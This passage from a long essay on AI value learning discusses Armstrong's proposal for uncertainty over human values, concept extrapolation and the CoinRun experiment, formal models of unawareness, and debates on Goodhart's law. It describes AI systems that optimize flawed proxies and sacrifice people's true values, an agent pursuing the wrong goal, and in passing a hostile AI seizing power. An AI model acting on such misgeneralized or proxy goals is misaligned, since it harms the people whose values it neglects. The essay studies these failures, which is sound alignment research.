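E(Δ | π₀) − E(Δ | π*) > E(W | π*) − E(W | π₀).

The right-hand side can't be negative, because π* maximizes W. The inequality therefore rules out many values of Δ and breaks the symmetry. It also becomes stricter as the AI becomes more powerful, because the AI can then raise W further above the default.

In the living room example, the detour is the default and scores −10, while the straight route scores −6 under W. The robot assigns equal probability to the straight route's unrepresented effect being +10 or −10. These average to zero, so it goes straight. Then someone warns the robot that maximizing W is worse than taking the detour. The warning rules out +10, so the straight route's score falls to −16 and the robot takes the detour.

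A third route, past an umbrella stand, might score −7 under W. The warning was about the straight route, so if the unrepresented effects of the two routes are unrelated, the third still averages −7 and the robot takes it. One commenter objected more generally that unless the AI knows something about the structure of Δ, it will find a different policy with a very high W that the warning doesn't cover. This is the nearest unblocked strategy problem again. Armstrong replied that "you can't get too much work from a single bit of information", and that he would go on to add more information.

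### Missing variables and wrong proportions

His reply to Dai had already moved from uncertainty to fuzziness, which is indeterminacy that no further facts would remove. He gave the example of a person who has never thought about population ethics, the part of ethics that deals with how many people there should be. An AI could run a hundred reasonable simulations in which the person meets the subject in slightly different ways. Suppose the person favours the highest total happiness in 45 of them, the highest average in 15, and some compromise in 40. The AI would then know everything there is to know about the person's potential opinions, but someone would still have to choose. The AI could adopt the most popular view, weight the three views by 45, 15 and 40, or weight them equally.

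This means that part of Δ in the original proposal is a decision, which an AI can't learn from people's corrections, however many it observes. Armstrong concluded that designers should focus on how they want an AI to extend unclear values. In the comments on the 2019 post, he also doubted that any Bayesian framework describes this well.

By July 2021 he had also become less hopeful about the missing values. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, he wrote that the Goodhart problem "will always remain if we miss some of the key variables". For example, if an AI's target includes only world GDP and human survival, no formula combining those two variables will make it care about happiness.

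He then considered an AI that knows all the variables but is unsure which of them matter. Some variables add to the total value. Others, such as the existence of conscious minds, are necessary, and the total falls to zero if any one of them fails. Others, such as suffering, become disastrous if they go too far in the wrong direction. Suppose there are ten candidates for the necessary group and two of them belong there. The expected loss from letting one candidate fail is then a fifth of the total. If the designers believe that only one of the ten belongs there, the AI will estimate the loss at a tenth, which is too low but still gives it a strong reason to protect all ten. But if the designers wrongly list conscious minds as merely valuable, the AI may trade them all away for something else.

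Designers can therefore be careless about proportions, but not about which variables they include or how they group them. This counts against using the gridworld as a model of the whole problem, because the robot succeeded there by correcting a proportion.

### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong responded by looking for ways an AI could add variables as it learned more. He had come to think that researchers spend too much effort approximating an ideal model that contains every possibility, and too little on the step from one imperfect model to the next. People can describe that step in Bayesian terms once they know which feature was missing, but the hard part is noticing the feature and deciding what to do about it.

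In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong said that a model splinters when the concepts behind an AI's goals stop applying. Concept extrapolation means extending those concepts to the new situation. Physicists did this with energy, which meant something slightly different after relativity but was still recognizably the same idea. Sometimes a concept can be extended in more than one way. The old idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how hot people feel. When the concept is a value or a goal, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, call the task value extrapolation.

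One of Armstrong's examples is an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad" written on them. As long as the words and expressions match, the AI has no reason to tell them apart. When it meets an unsmiling face with "happy" written on it, it should notice that its goal could have referred to either the expression or the word, and generate both as candidates. It can do this without a label telling it how to classify the new picture.

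Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman founded Aligned AI, a company in Oxford, to work on value extrapolation. In *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* (2022), he wrote that value extrapolation is necessary for alignment and almost sufficient. Several commenters asked what had changed, and one saw little in the approach beyond training several models on the same data and asking a human when they disagreed. Another asked how he would know that he had solved the problem. Armstrong listed evidence that would convince him, though he agreed the list wasn't very novel. It included success wherever full testing is possible, a much better theory, and failed attempts to break the method.

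In the interview, Armstrong described asking a human as a stopgap for current systems. He thought one of the bigger challenges was "having the right extrapolation as a candidate", and that most of the problem is solved once an AI is hesitating between videos of happy people and actual happy people. He also said that no theory shows the task to be possible or impossible. He argued that people's existing judgments about situations they could realistically meet contain a finite amount of information, and he believed an AI could safely extend those judgments to very different situations. He considered this mainly an experimental question.

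Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reported one such experiment in *CoinRun*, using a simple video game of the same name in which an agent crosses a level full of obstacles to collect a coin. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the far right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. A simple program that always moved right collected it in 55.50 per cent, so the trained agent's small advantage probably came only from surviving the obstacles better. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin behind it.

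The researchers then let another agent explore 50 of the new levels without any reward. Their algorithm, ACE, compared the scenes this agent saw with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate goals: reaching the right-hand side and getting the coin. An agent that maximized the average of the two collected the coin in 65.42 per cent of levels. When a human looked at one picture for each candidate and chose the coin, the figure rose to 71.70 per cent.

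These results support part of the 2019 proposal. The algorithm produced a goal that the standard agent had missed, and an agent that kept both goals open did better than an agent that had settled on the wrong one. But the test covered only one game and two candidate goals, and ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't check how it found them. The coin was also on the screen throughout training, so ACE only had to separate two things that the agent had always seen together to generate the second candidate.

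## Can probabilities be given to possibilities nobody has conceived of?

The *CoinRun* algorithm had pictures of the coin to work from, but an agent has nothing from which to propose a value nobody has conceived of. Decision theorists say an agent is unaware of a possibility when it lacks the concept of it, which is different from being unsure whether it holds. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) uses an example from the economist Oliver Hart, who planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid a driveway where he wanted it. Hart didn't know about the regulations, and he didn't know that he didn't know, because the question had never occurred to him.

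### Why a list of states leaves no room for unawareness

Standard decision theory describes uncertainty with a state space, the set of all the ways the world might be. Each state specifies an answer to every question the model covers, and an event is the set of states in which something is true. A model that covers only whether the city allows the driveway and whether the builders finish by June has four states. To spread probability over them, Hart would have to assign a number to the two in which the city forbids the driveway. Even zero would express an opinion about the regulations, which someone unaware of them doesn't have.

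Some economists hoped to avoid this by letting the agent draw too few conclusions from what happens. Dekel and colleagues illustrate the idea with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog barks at human intruders and a cat howls at dogs. On a quiet night, Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson doesn't notice that the silence means anything, so he still thinks there could have been a human intruder, a dog or no intruder. He doesn't know that there was a human intruder, doesn't know that he doesn't know, and so on at every level, which looks like unawareness. But Dekel and colleagues found that Watson, in this model, is aware of his own unawareness of a human intruder. A person can suspect that he is overlooking something, but he can't know that what he is overlooking is a human intruder.

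They then proved that the trouble is general. Their theorem uses three axioms about an agent and any event E:

- Plausibility: an agent who is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- KU introspection: an agent never knows that she is unaware of E in particular.
- AU introspection: an agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

The usual models add necessitation, the assumption that an agent knows whatever is true in every state.

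Now suppose Hart is unaware of the driveway ban. By AU introspection, he is unaware of this unawareness. By plausibility, he therefore doesn't know that he doesn't know about it. But by KU introspection, there is no state in which he knows that he is unaware of the ban. "Hart doesn't know that he is unaware of the ban" is then true in every state, so by necessitation he does know it. This is a contradiction, so Hart can't have been unaware of the ban. In symbols, with U for unawareness, K for knowledge, ¬ for "not" and Ω for the set of all states,

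U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

Monotonicity is the assumption that an agent who knows something also knows what follows from it. Replacing necessitation with monotonicity hardly helps, because an agent who is unaware of even one thing then knows nothing.

Dekel and colleagues argue that the problem arises because states in these models serve as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of the world, but an agent who is unaware of something should have less complete descriptions than the analyst.

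Fritz and Lederman (2016) object in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* that the theorem needs the axioms to hold in every state, including states that are in the model only to describe what the agent imagines. If the axioms have to hold only in states that represent real situations, an ordinary model with three states can contain an unaware agent. But they also prove a new impossibility result, which needs its axioms to hold in only one state. It assumes that anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of p and of q, and that anyone aware of "not p" is aware of p. Whether this matters depends on what "aware" means. It could mean attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, or being able to process it, and they argue that ordinary state spaces may fail for one of these but can work for the other two. For example, a designer who forgets vases while writing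 a reward function has failed to attend to them, whereas people lacked the concept that human value is fragile before anyone had thought of it.

### State spaces with different vocabularies

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) separated the two jobs by using several state spaces. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) explains that each space has its own vocabulary, and that a projection turns a state in a richer space into a state in a poorer one by erasing whatever the poorer vocabulary can't express.

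In the living room, the richer space might have four states, covering whether the baby is safe and whether the vase is whole. The poorer space has two, covering only the baby. When the robot has broken the vase without hitting the baby, it considers only one state possible, "baby safe" in the poorer space, where "the vase is broken" is neither true nor false. The robot can know that the baby is safe while knowing nothing about the vase, and all three axioms hold. Agents in this model keep most of the usual properties of knowledge, but they recognize that they don't know something only if they are aware of it.

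*A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) avoids the impossibility by slightly weakening one of the axioms. Holliday also criticizes a common definition, on which an agent is unaware of E if she doesn't know E and doesn't know that she doesn't know it. An investor might be convinced that a firm is profitable when it is really committing fraud. He doesn't know that the firm is profitable, since it isn't, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, since he thinks he does. The definition therefore counts him as unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he is thinking about it. An AI that is certain of a wrong value for a variable is in the investor's position, while an AI that lacks the variable is in Hart's position.

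In the living room model, only the analyst can see the richer space. The robot's own model has two states and no sign that they leave anything out. Armstrong's maximal model would require the AI to have something like the richest space, but then the AI would no longer be unaware.

### Knowing that there is something

Awareness of unawareness is more modest, in that the agent knows it has not conceived of some possibilities without knowing which. Dekel and colleagues accept that Watson could know this, since their axioms only rule out his knowing which event he is unaware of.

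Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo expressed the difference in a formal logic in 2009. Their logic allows statements that begin with "there is some p such that", where p can stand for any statement. An agent can then know that there is some p of which she is unaware, even though no particular p in her language makes that statement true. In this first version, an agent could not be unsure whether she was aware of everything. They later fixed this by letting the available language differ between possible worlds, so the agent can be unsure whether her own language is complete.

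An agent can also assign a probability to encountering something new without having a concept of it. In Schipper (2022), *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, the agent draws unfamiliar objects one at a time and labels each by when it first appeared. Before the first draw, she can have beliefs about whether the third object will be new or a repeat of the first. Anyone can later settle a bet on this by looking at the objects.

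Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, include unimagined outcomes in a theory of choice. To the outcomes the agent can name, they add one outcome x, defined only as "none of the above". Their example is a choice between two medications for the same complaint, each of which can succeed, fail or have some effect nobody has imagined. A state gives the outcome of each medication, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states, and the agent can fully describe the four that don't include x. The outcome x covers every case, whether there turn out to be no unimagined outcomes, one or many.

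People must be able to settle every bet in the theory. So someone can promise to deliver x in a state where one of the medications has an unimagined effect, but not in a state where both simply succeed, because then nothing new has turned up to deliver.

### What happens to the old probabilities

An agent with a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on my list", will sometimes find out what was missing. Suppose a household robot's list has three values: quiet, unbroken belongings and punctuality. The robot assigns probabilities to what the owner's next complaint will be about. Then it overhears a conversation about privacy, which is not on the list.

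Reverse Bayesianism, a rule that Karni and Vierø introduced in 2013, tells the robot to keep the relative probabilities of the old possibilities. Ordinary Bayesian updating rules out a possibility and scales the others up in proportion. Here the agent adds a possibility and, if it needs to make room, scales the others down in proportion. The robot could follow the rule in either of these ways:

| Next complaint | Before | After, with privacy taken from the catch-all | After, if the robot also trusts its list less |
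|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Belongings | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Punctuality | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Privacy | not on the list | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Something else | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The first three stay in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2. The rule doesn't determine how likely a complaint about privacy is, or whether the catch-all should shrink. Karni and Vierø allow it to shrink or grow. When explorers mapped an unknown region, less remained to discover, while the discovery of atoms suggested that there was more to learn than anyone had thought.

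The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that a discovery can also change the ratios. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner enter a friend's house on an evening when the partner was supposed to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the initial probability was 0.1 for an affair and 0.9 for an innocent friendship, and that the probability of the visit was 0.5 given an affair and 0.05 given a friendship. After the visit, the probability of an affair is about 53 per cent. If the possibility of a party raises the probability of the visit given a friendship from 0.05 to 0.25, the probability of an affair falls to about 18 per cent.

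A defender of the rule could say that the 0.05 was a mistake all along and the person is now correcting it. But the person found the mistake by thinking of the party, and nobody can tell in advance which of the person's other judgments depend on a similar gap.

Anna Mahtani's counterexample depends on how the possibilities are described. A guest in a flat hears singing in the shower. As far as the guest knows, only the landlord and one tenant, Bob, live there, and either is equally likely to be singing. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" therefore both have a probability of one half. Then it occurs to the guest that there might be a second tenant. The guest can't now preserve both ratios, because if the landlord and Bob stay equally likely, "a tenant" becomes likelier than the landlord, and if the landlord and "a tenant" stay equally likely, Bob becomes less likely than the landlord.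 A robot that has treated "the vase" and "an ornament" as the same thing will also have to choose which ratio to preserve when it first notices a clock on the mantelpiece.

*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) proposes a more flexible rule for discoveries that come with evidence. A patient thinks he has disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that C has two variants and that his tests rule out the second. The patient first divides the probability of C between the variants, say equally, and then updates as usual. A, B and the remaining variant of C then have probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A is still twice as likely as B, because the evidence counts against neither, but C is now less likely relative to both.

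Under this rule, old ratios can change only when the evidence rules out part of an old possibility. Sometimes the evidence rules out part of every old possibility. If the robot learns that people care whether it asks permission, and then that it failed to ask, this rules out part of every kind of errand it knows about. Piermont calls such a case a paradigm shift, and his rule then puts almost no limit on the new probabilities, except that whatever was impossible before remains impossible. The rule also doesn't fit the surprise party example, because the suggestion rules out no part of either an affair or a friendship.

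### What does a catch-all predict, and what is it worth?

Assigning the catch-all a probability of 0.20 is easier than updating it, because Bayes' theorem requires the probability of each observation given each hypothesis. "The owner values quiet" makes some behaviour more likely than other behaviour, but "the owner values something else" doesn't predict any particular behaviour. Suppose the owner cancels the robot's next errand, which has a probability of 0.1 if the robot has violated any of the three named values. If the cancellation has a probability of 0.01 under the catch-all, the probability of "something else" falls from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent. If the cancellation has a probability of 0.9 under the catch-all, the probability of "something else" rises to 69 per cent. The robot has no basis for choosing between 0.01 and 0.9 unless it has some idea what the missing value might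 be.

The catch-all needs a utility as well as a probability. In the example of the two medications, one has been in use for years, and the other is newly approved and more effective. Suppose a success has a utility of 10 and a failure 0. The old drug has a 1 per cent chance of an unimagined effect and otherwise works 60 per cent of the time, while the new one has a 5 per cent chance and otherwise works 80 per cent of the time. If u is the utility of the unimagined effect, the old drug's expected utility is 5.94 + 0.01u and the new one's is 7.6 + 0.05u. The new drug is better only if u is above −41.5, so even with all the probabilities, the agent can't choose between the drugs without some estimate of u.

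Karni and Vierø infer u from choices. A patient who refuses the new drug has a u below −41.5. They interpret a u this low as fear of the unknown, and a higher u as a more optimistic attitude. This describes the patient but is not evidence about what the drug will do. An AI's designers would have to supply u themselves.

In a later paper, *Lost in objective translation* (2022), Vierø criticized the assumption that every unknown has the same utility. She points out that the same person might expect pleasant surprises from artificial intelligence in radiology and terrible ones from its use in warfare. She allows an agent to have several unknowns, such as "something good" and "something terrible". With one good and one bad unknown, a choice about vaccination with two known outcomes has 16 states, instead of the nine it has with a single unknown. This is more realistic, because surprises can be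 good or bad. An unexpected side effect, for example, led to the drug sildenafil being sold as Viagra. But an agent that labels an unknown "terrible" has already judged how bad it is, and that judgment must have a source.

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, apply the same idea to an agent that learns how causes work by acting. The agent believes in certain causal models but expects that something may happen that none of them can explain. It has a number ξ(a) for the chance that act a leads to such a surprise, and a single guess v* for the value of being surprised. The value of an act is then

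ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (the act's value according to the models the agent believes).

In one of their examples, a colonial governor considers paying a bounty on dead cobras. In his model, the bounty is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth −2. He hasn't foreseen that people will breed cobras to collect the bounty, which makes its real value −5. Suppose he allows for surprises but counts only the immediate payoff. Even if he correctly guesses that v* is −5, a 20 per cent chance of surprise makes the bounty worth −1.8, so he still offers it. At 30 per cent it is worth −2.2, and he does nothing. If he sets v* at zero, a greater chance of surprise makes the bounty look better.

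Halpern and colleagues also describe a fictional tribe that prays every morning to make the sun rise. Unlike the governor, who finds out that he was wrong, the tribe never sees evidence against its model, because it always prays and the sun always rises. In that model, a morning with prayer is worth 9 and one without is worth nothing. If the tribe thought that skipping the prayer had a one-in-ten chance of revealing something unforeseen, it would skip it only if v* were above 90. An AI could likewise be right to expect surprises somewhere and still choose only actions that never reveal one.

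### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that people who want to do what is best for everyone over the whole future are not justified in assuming either that the unknown effects of two acts cancel out or that they resemble the known ones.

His argument against cancelling starts with the example of a campaign for the welfare of digital minds. Suppose its supporters at first think its undiscovered effects are as likely to be good as bad. Then they realize that public sympathy for AIs might help a hostile AI seize power. This discovery should affect what they expect of the effects they still haven't discovered, and it would be a coincidence if the good and bad remained exactly balanced.

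A Bayesian can reply that balanced beliefs are allowed to become unbalanced later. Someone with a coin of unknown bias can give heads a probability of one half, knowing that the first toss will change it. DiGiovanni's better point is that the campaigners, unlike the person with the coin, already have reasons to expect both hidden benefits and hidden harms, with no way of weighing them against each other. Treating these as equal would claim a precision the campaigners don't have.

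The possibilities that occur to people may not resemble the ones that don't, because they are a biased sample. People think of what interests them, what their friends discuss and what their community already believes. We can't assume this bias is zero just because we don't know its direction. Past success is also limited evidence. An altruist in 1800 who promoted peace and philosophical reflection would have done well by the standards of human welfare since then, but someone who wanted to save souls might consider modern philosophy a disaster. And the causes that shaped two centuries on Earth may not be the ones that matter most in the far future.

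DiGiovanni therefore represents beliefs with a set of probability distributions, and counts one act as better than another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them. If the utility of the unimagined effect in the medication example could be anything from −100 to 100, the new drug's advantage would lie between −2.34 and 5.66, and neither drug would count as better. Acts can also be impossible to rank when people know the possibilities but can describe them only vaguely. In one of his examples, a good future is worth 70 to 75, a mediocre one 40 to 65 and a bad one 0 to 30. A policy moves ten percentage points of probability from mediocre to good and one from mediocre to bad. Its effect on expected value ranges from −0.15 to +3.4, so it does not count as an improvement.

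The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that reasonable uncertainty is wide enough to undermine the case for reducing risks from AI, while DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how easily such efforts could backfire. Jesse Clifton considered another response, in which people choose the act that does better on the effects they can weigh and set aside the effects they can't. DiGiovanni objects that the result depends on how people group the effects. For example, a donation that clearly saves lives now might also slightly reduce the chance of an enormous happy population later, and someone could treat either as the effect they can weigh.

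Two other replies are more important for an AI that follows human values. DiGiovanni accepts that people can choose a present or treat a headache without worrying about what they haven't conceived of, because those choices rarely depend on it. The same is true of most choices a household robot makes, but not of those made by an AI that reshapes an economy. The second reply is that there can be a reason to expect unknown effects to be bad. An AI that pushes the world as hard as it can towards a few known values has such a reason if Neth's condition of Actual Balance holds, but the AI needs evidence that it does.

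So an AI can represent that its list of human values is incomplete, and it can assign a probability to meeting a value that isn't on the list. But it can't learn from the catch-all what that value would be, or whether a given act would serve or harm it.

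## Can one set of hypotheses contain every possible human value?

A catch-all hypothesis predicts nothing because it describes no particular value. Armstrong's maximal model would need to replace it with hypotheses that do, and include enough of them to cover everything people care about.

### A long list of features

One way to build a large hypothesis space is to list every feature of the world that people might care about, and treat each way of weighting the features as a hypothesis. Armstrong's example in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, a post that came before his 2019 proposal, has 1,005 variables. The AI knows that people care about five of them and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. The AI has a budget of 1,000 units, and spending x units on a variable raises it from zero to √x, so each extra unit raises it by less than the one before. Some of the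 unknown variables take 40 times as many units to raise by the same amount.

If 40 variables are expensive in this way, the AI's best plan for each of three targets works out as follows:

| Target | Each of the 5 known variables | Each of the 960 cheap unknowns | Each of the 40 expensive unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 5 known variables | 14.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected average of all 105 that matter | 8.27 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
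| Expected minimum of all 105 that matter | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

With the second target, the AI puts some resources into every variable but almost ignores those that require more, even though there is about a 99 per cent chance that people care about at least one of them. With the third target, neglecting a single variable spoils the result, which reflects the idea that human value is fragile. The AI therefore protects all 1,005 variables equally, without ever finding out which ones matter.

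This is close to what Armstrong wanted, but somebody had to give the AI the list. He acknowledged that the list would be hard to draw up, and he left open what to do about a variable that people might want either high or low. One commenter suspected that there would be too many variables to compute with. Weights on a list also can't represent a preference for matching candlesticks unless somebody has thought to list pairs.

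### Every utility function a program can compute

A much larger space, which needs no list, contains every computer program that reads a description of how the world might go and outputs a number. Each program is a candidate utility function. A program can express a preference for pairs as easily as one for vases, so this space includes all the weightings above and many other utility functions.

The AI then needs a prior over infinitely many programs. It can't give them all the same probability, because the total would not be one. The usual solution is a simplicity prior, a formal version of Occam's razor that halves a program's probability for each extra bit of length. If the true values take 100 more bits to specify than some crude approximation, they start out about 10³⁰ times less probable. Evidence can make up this difference, but only if the true values and the approximation predict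 different observations. Other priors have a similar drawback, since only finitely many programs can have a probability above any given level.

No real AI could use the whole space. To compare all the programs, it would have to know which of them ever produce an output, and no program can work that out in general. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that uses every computable hypothesis. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy point out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) that running it takes a halting oracle, a device that could tell which programs finish, and that none of its hypotheses contains such a device. Even this ideal reasoner therefore can't model a world that contains another reasoner like itself. An ordinary AI has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it is part of the world it is trying to model.

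A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a 2025 introduction to the same line of research, doubted that learning always requires an exact simulation. Suppose someone scores networks by the size of either the largest group of points that are all linked to one another or the largest group with no links between them. Both are extremely hard to compute for large networks. But a learner can find out which rule the person uses by asking for the score of a network in which every point is linked to every other. The first rule gives the total number of points and the second gives one. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody is likely to find a hypothesis space that people can write down, that an AI can feasibly learn from, and that contains an exact description of the universe.

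Human values may be much simpler than the universe, so this reply doesn't show that they lie outside every usable hypothesis space. But the AI has to apply a utility function to its model of the world, and if that model doesn't represent vases, the AI can't apply a function that counts them.

### Predicting without a correct hypothesis

Bayesian learning relies on realizability, the assumption that at least one hypothesis is correct, to be reliable. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses an agent that predicts coin flips to show what can happen when this assumption is false. The agent assumes the flips are independent and the coin has some fixed bias. After h heads in n flips, it assigns a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) to the next flip being heads.

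If the coin has a fixed bias, this figure approaches it. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the figure approaches one half, which misses the pattern but is otherwise reasonable. Suppose instead that the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 31 flips the agent has seen 21 heads, so it gives the next head a probability of two thirds, and the next 32 flips are all tails. At the end of every run, the agent favors the side that just came up, and the next run is all the other side. More evidence doesn't help because none of the agent's hypotheses describes runs.

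### Does averaging over wrong functions help?

Demski had this assumption in mind in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, his reply to Armstrong. In it, he withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats at least the regressional kind of Goodhart's law.

An AI that maximizes expected utility adds up its candidate utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, and the sum is itself a utility function. The robot that gave a 20 per cent chance to a ten-point penalty for breaking a vase chose its route as if it were certain that the penalty was two points. If slightly wrong functions are dangerous to optimize, Demski saw no reason why an average of them should be safe. The average may be closer to the truth, and may then be optimized further before it fails, but he considered this only a difference of degree.

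A Bayesian might answer that once the AI has put numbers on its uncertainty, it can do no better than maximize expected value. Demski agreed that this would be true if the true function were drawn at random from the AI's distribution, or if the distribution captured the designers' exact beliefs. He thought neither condition was realistic, because the world is far more complicated than any distribution someone could write into a machine.

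The *AISC team report* (2023), from a group studying AIs that optimize less than fully, supports both sides of this. The group modelled a proxy as the true value plus an error that averages zero. The act with the highest proxy score usually has a positive error, so the proxy overrates it. An AI with the right distribution allows for this. In one example, the errors are much larger for some acts than for others, so a very high score is mostly a sign of a large error, and the AI does better to choose an act with a moderate score. But an AI with only an estimate of the right distribution is maximizing a proxy again. A distribution over possible distributions would also be an estimate, so the group expected no improvement from adding more levels. The same is true of the meta-prior that Wei Dai had asked Armstrong about.

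Demski preferred to ask for calibration, meaning that an agent's estimates match the results on average. Suppose an AI finds that acts it scored above 0.99 have turned out to be worth 0.5. A calibrated learner will lower such scores and choose something it scored at 0.989 instead. A Bayesian learner may repeat the mistake forever if none of its hypotheses allows for it. Demski thought that Armstrong's robot, which raised its owners' estimate from one in six to one in three, was doing something like calibration. But calibration depends on a record of similar cases, so it gives little protection in an extreme situation that the AI has created for the first time.

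### How a correct hypothesis can lose

Even if the true function is in the space, the AI may still sacrifice it. Take three candidates and two options:

| Option | Wrong function 1 (0.35) | Wrong function 2 (0.35) | True function (0.30) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | −20 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The AI chooses A, which is a disaster for people, even though the true function is nearly as probable as either of the other two. A probability of 0.3 sets the rate at which the AI will trade losses under the true function for gains under the others, but doesn't reserve 30 per cent of the world's resources for what people want. If every function runs from 0 to 1, the true one is guaranteed some influence only if its probability is above one half. Below that, an option that is perfect under all the other functions and worthless under the true one may still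 score highest.

Demski expected real cases to be less bad than this, because all the plausible candidate functions have to fit the same evidence about people and so will tend to agree. For example, if the second wrong function gave option A −5 instead of 10, A's expected utility would fall to −4.25 and the AI would choose B.

Armstrong replied that the figure of one half applies only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. If value is fragile, losing a key variable reduces value far more than it would under a linear function. If the true loss is −100, option A's expected utility drops to −23, so B is better. Any loss greater than about 20.3 would make B better.

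This reply works only if the AI measures all three functions on a suitable scale. Armstrong himself later recommended rescaling the candidate functions, because an AI will otherwise mostly pursue whichever one is easiest to satisfy. Suppose the designers rescale so that the difference between A and B is one point under each function. Option A then scores 0.7 and option B 0.3, whether the true loss was −20 or −100. Other rescaling methods would preserve more of the difference between those losses, though Armstrong says that all the standard ones introduce some distortion. Fragility therefore protects the true values only if somebody has told the AI how a loss under one function compares with a gain under another.

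Demski also mentioned combining the candidates by multiplying their scores instead of adding them, with each score raised to the power of its candidate's probability. If no score can be negative, an option that scores zero under any candidate scores zero overall, so the AI never gives up one function completely to score higher on the others. He suspected that this rule would have its own problems.

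### When is a mixture safe to maximize?

Later in 2019, Armstrong set out the conditions under which he thought an AI could maximize a mixture with little risk from Goodhart's law. In his first example, a robot earns a point for each turn it spends on the correct square, and it assigns a 50.1 per cent probability to the left square being correct and 49.9 per cent to the right. The result is lopsided, since the robot goes left and stays there for ever. Yet even a person who cared only about the right square would have agreed to the rule beforehand, without knowing which square would be more likely, because walking back and forth wastes turns.

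Armstrong concluded that people object to such results because they know things about their own values that the example leaves out. For instance, most good things bring diminishing returns. Suppose that after two turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 0.59 points instead of one. Another turn on the left then has an expected value of 0.30, compared with 0.50 for a first turn on the right, so the robot has a reason to divide its time. The example also leaves out the possibility of compromise. A third square worth 0.7 points if left is correct and 0.5 if right is correct would have an expected value of 0.60, higher than either of the original two.

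His four conditions were:

- The AI maximizes the whole mixture, and not just its most probable member.
- The ideal function is one of the candidates, and the prior does not penalize it.
- The designers have rescaled the candidates so that easy ones don't dominate.
- If people's values have diminishing returns, the candidates reflect this.

He thought the second would be the hardest to ensure. The usual fear is that a proxy is too simple, so any preference for simple hypotheses, deliberate or accidental, works against the ideal function. But an AI with infinitely many hypotheses has to favour some of them, and the standard way is to favour the short ones. A designer can enlarge the space to make sure it includes the right function, but this spreads the probability more thinly and leaves most of it on functions that are too simple. I think this is a more serious problem for the maximal model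 than the possibility that the right function is missing.

### Values that are present by definition

In the discussion of Demski's post, Armstrong accepted that realizability is necessary. He hoped to achieve it by defining human values as the output of a procedure that interprets observations of people using certain assumptions. The correct function is then in the space by definition, provided the space is large enough to contain whatever the procedure might produce. The procedure doesn't have to account for every future problem in advance, as long as it produces something that would detect a problem when it arose.

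Demski replied that people don't exactly have a utility function, and that designers would probably end up with a more robust procedure if they didn't assume realizability. The definition may also hide the original difficulty by moving the unknown unknown from the list of values to the procedure. If the procedure never uses any evidence that people care about privacy, its output will omit privacy and still count as correct.

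Another commenter suggested dropping the requirement that the true function be present. It would be enough if, whenever people's real values would rule out a plan, at least one candidate would rule it out too. This is easier to achieve than realizability, because a candidate can rule out the right plans for the wrong reasons. For example, a robot with no concept of a vase might still have a candidate on which the owner hates sudden noises. That candidate would count against knocking the vase onto a stone floor, but not onto a carpet thick enough to silence the fall.

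An AI that averages its candidates' scores may also choose a plan despite a low score from one of them, as in the choice between A and B. The commenter answered that the AI should ask a person whenever a plausible candidate gives a plan a very low score. Demski agreed that the AI would have reason to ask, but only up to a point. Once learning more would take more resources than it can spare, it will optimize whatever mixture of candidates remains. The candidates mostly give similar scores to familiar plans, because they all fit the same data. Their scores for strange plans differ much more, so a strong optimizer may well find a strange plan that scores extraordinarily high on most candidates and terribly on one or two.

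The commenter compared this to looking after a pet alien that can say only a little about what it likes. Before trying a very unusual idea for making the alien happy, a careful owner would try to think of a theory that fits everything known about it but implies that the idea would kill it. An AI could test its plans the same way. This would find some of the missing objections, but only those the AI could think of.

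### Behaviour that fits any set of values

Even if an AI could use an enormous space that contained the right function, it would still have to find that function by observing people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation alone is not enough to identify it.

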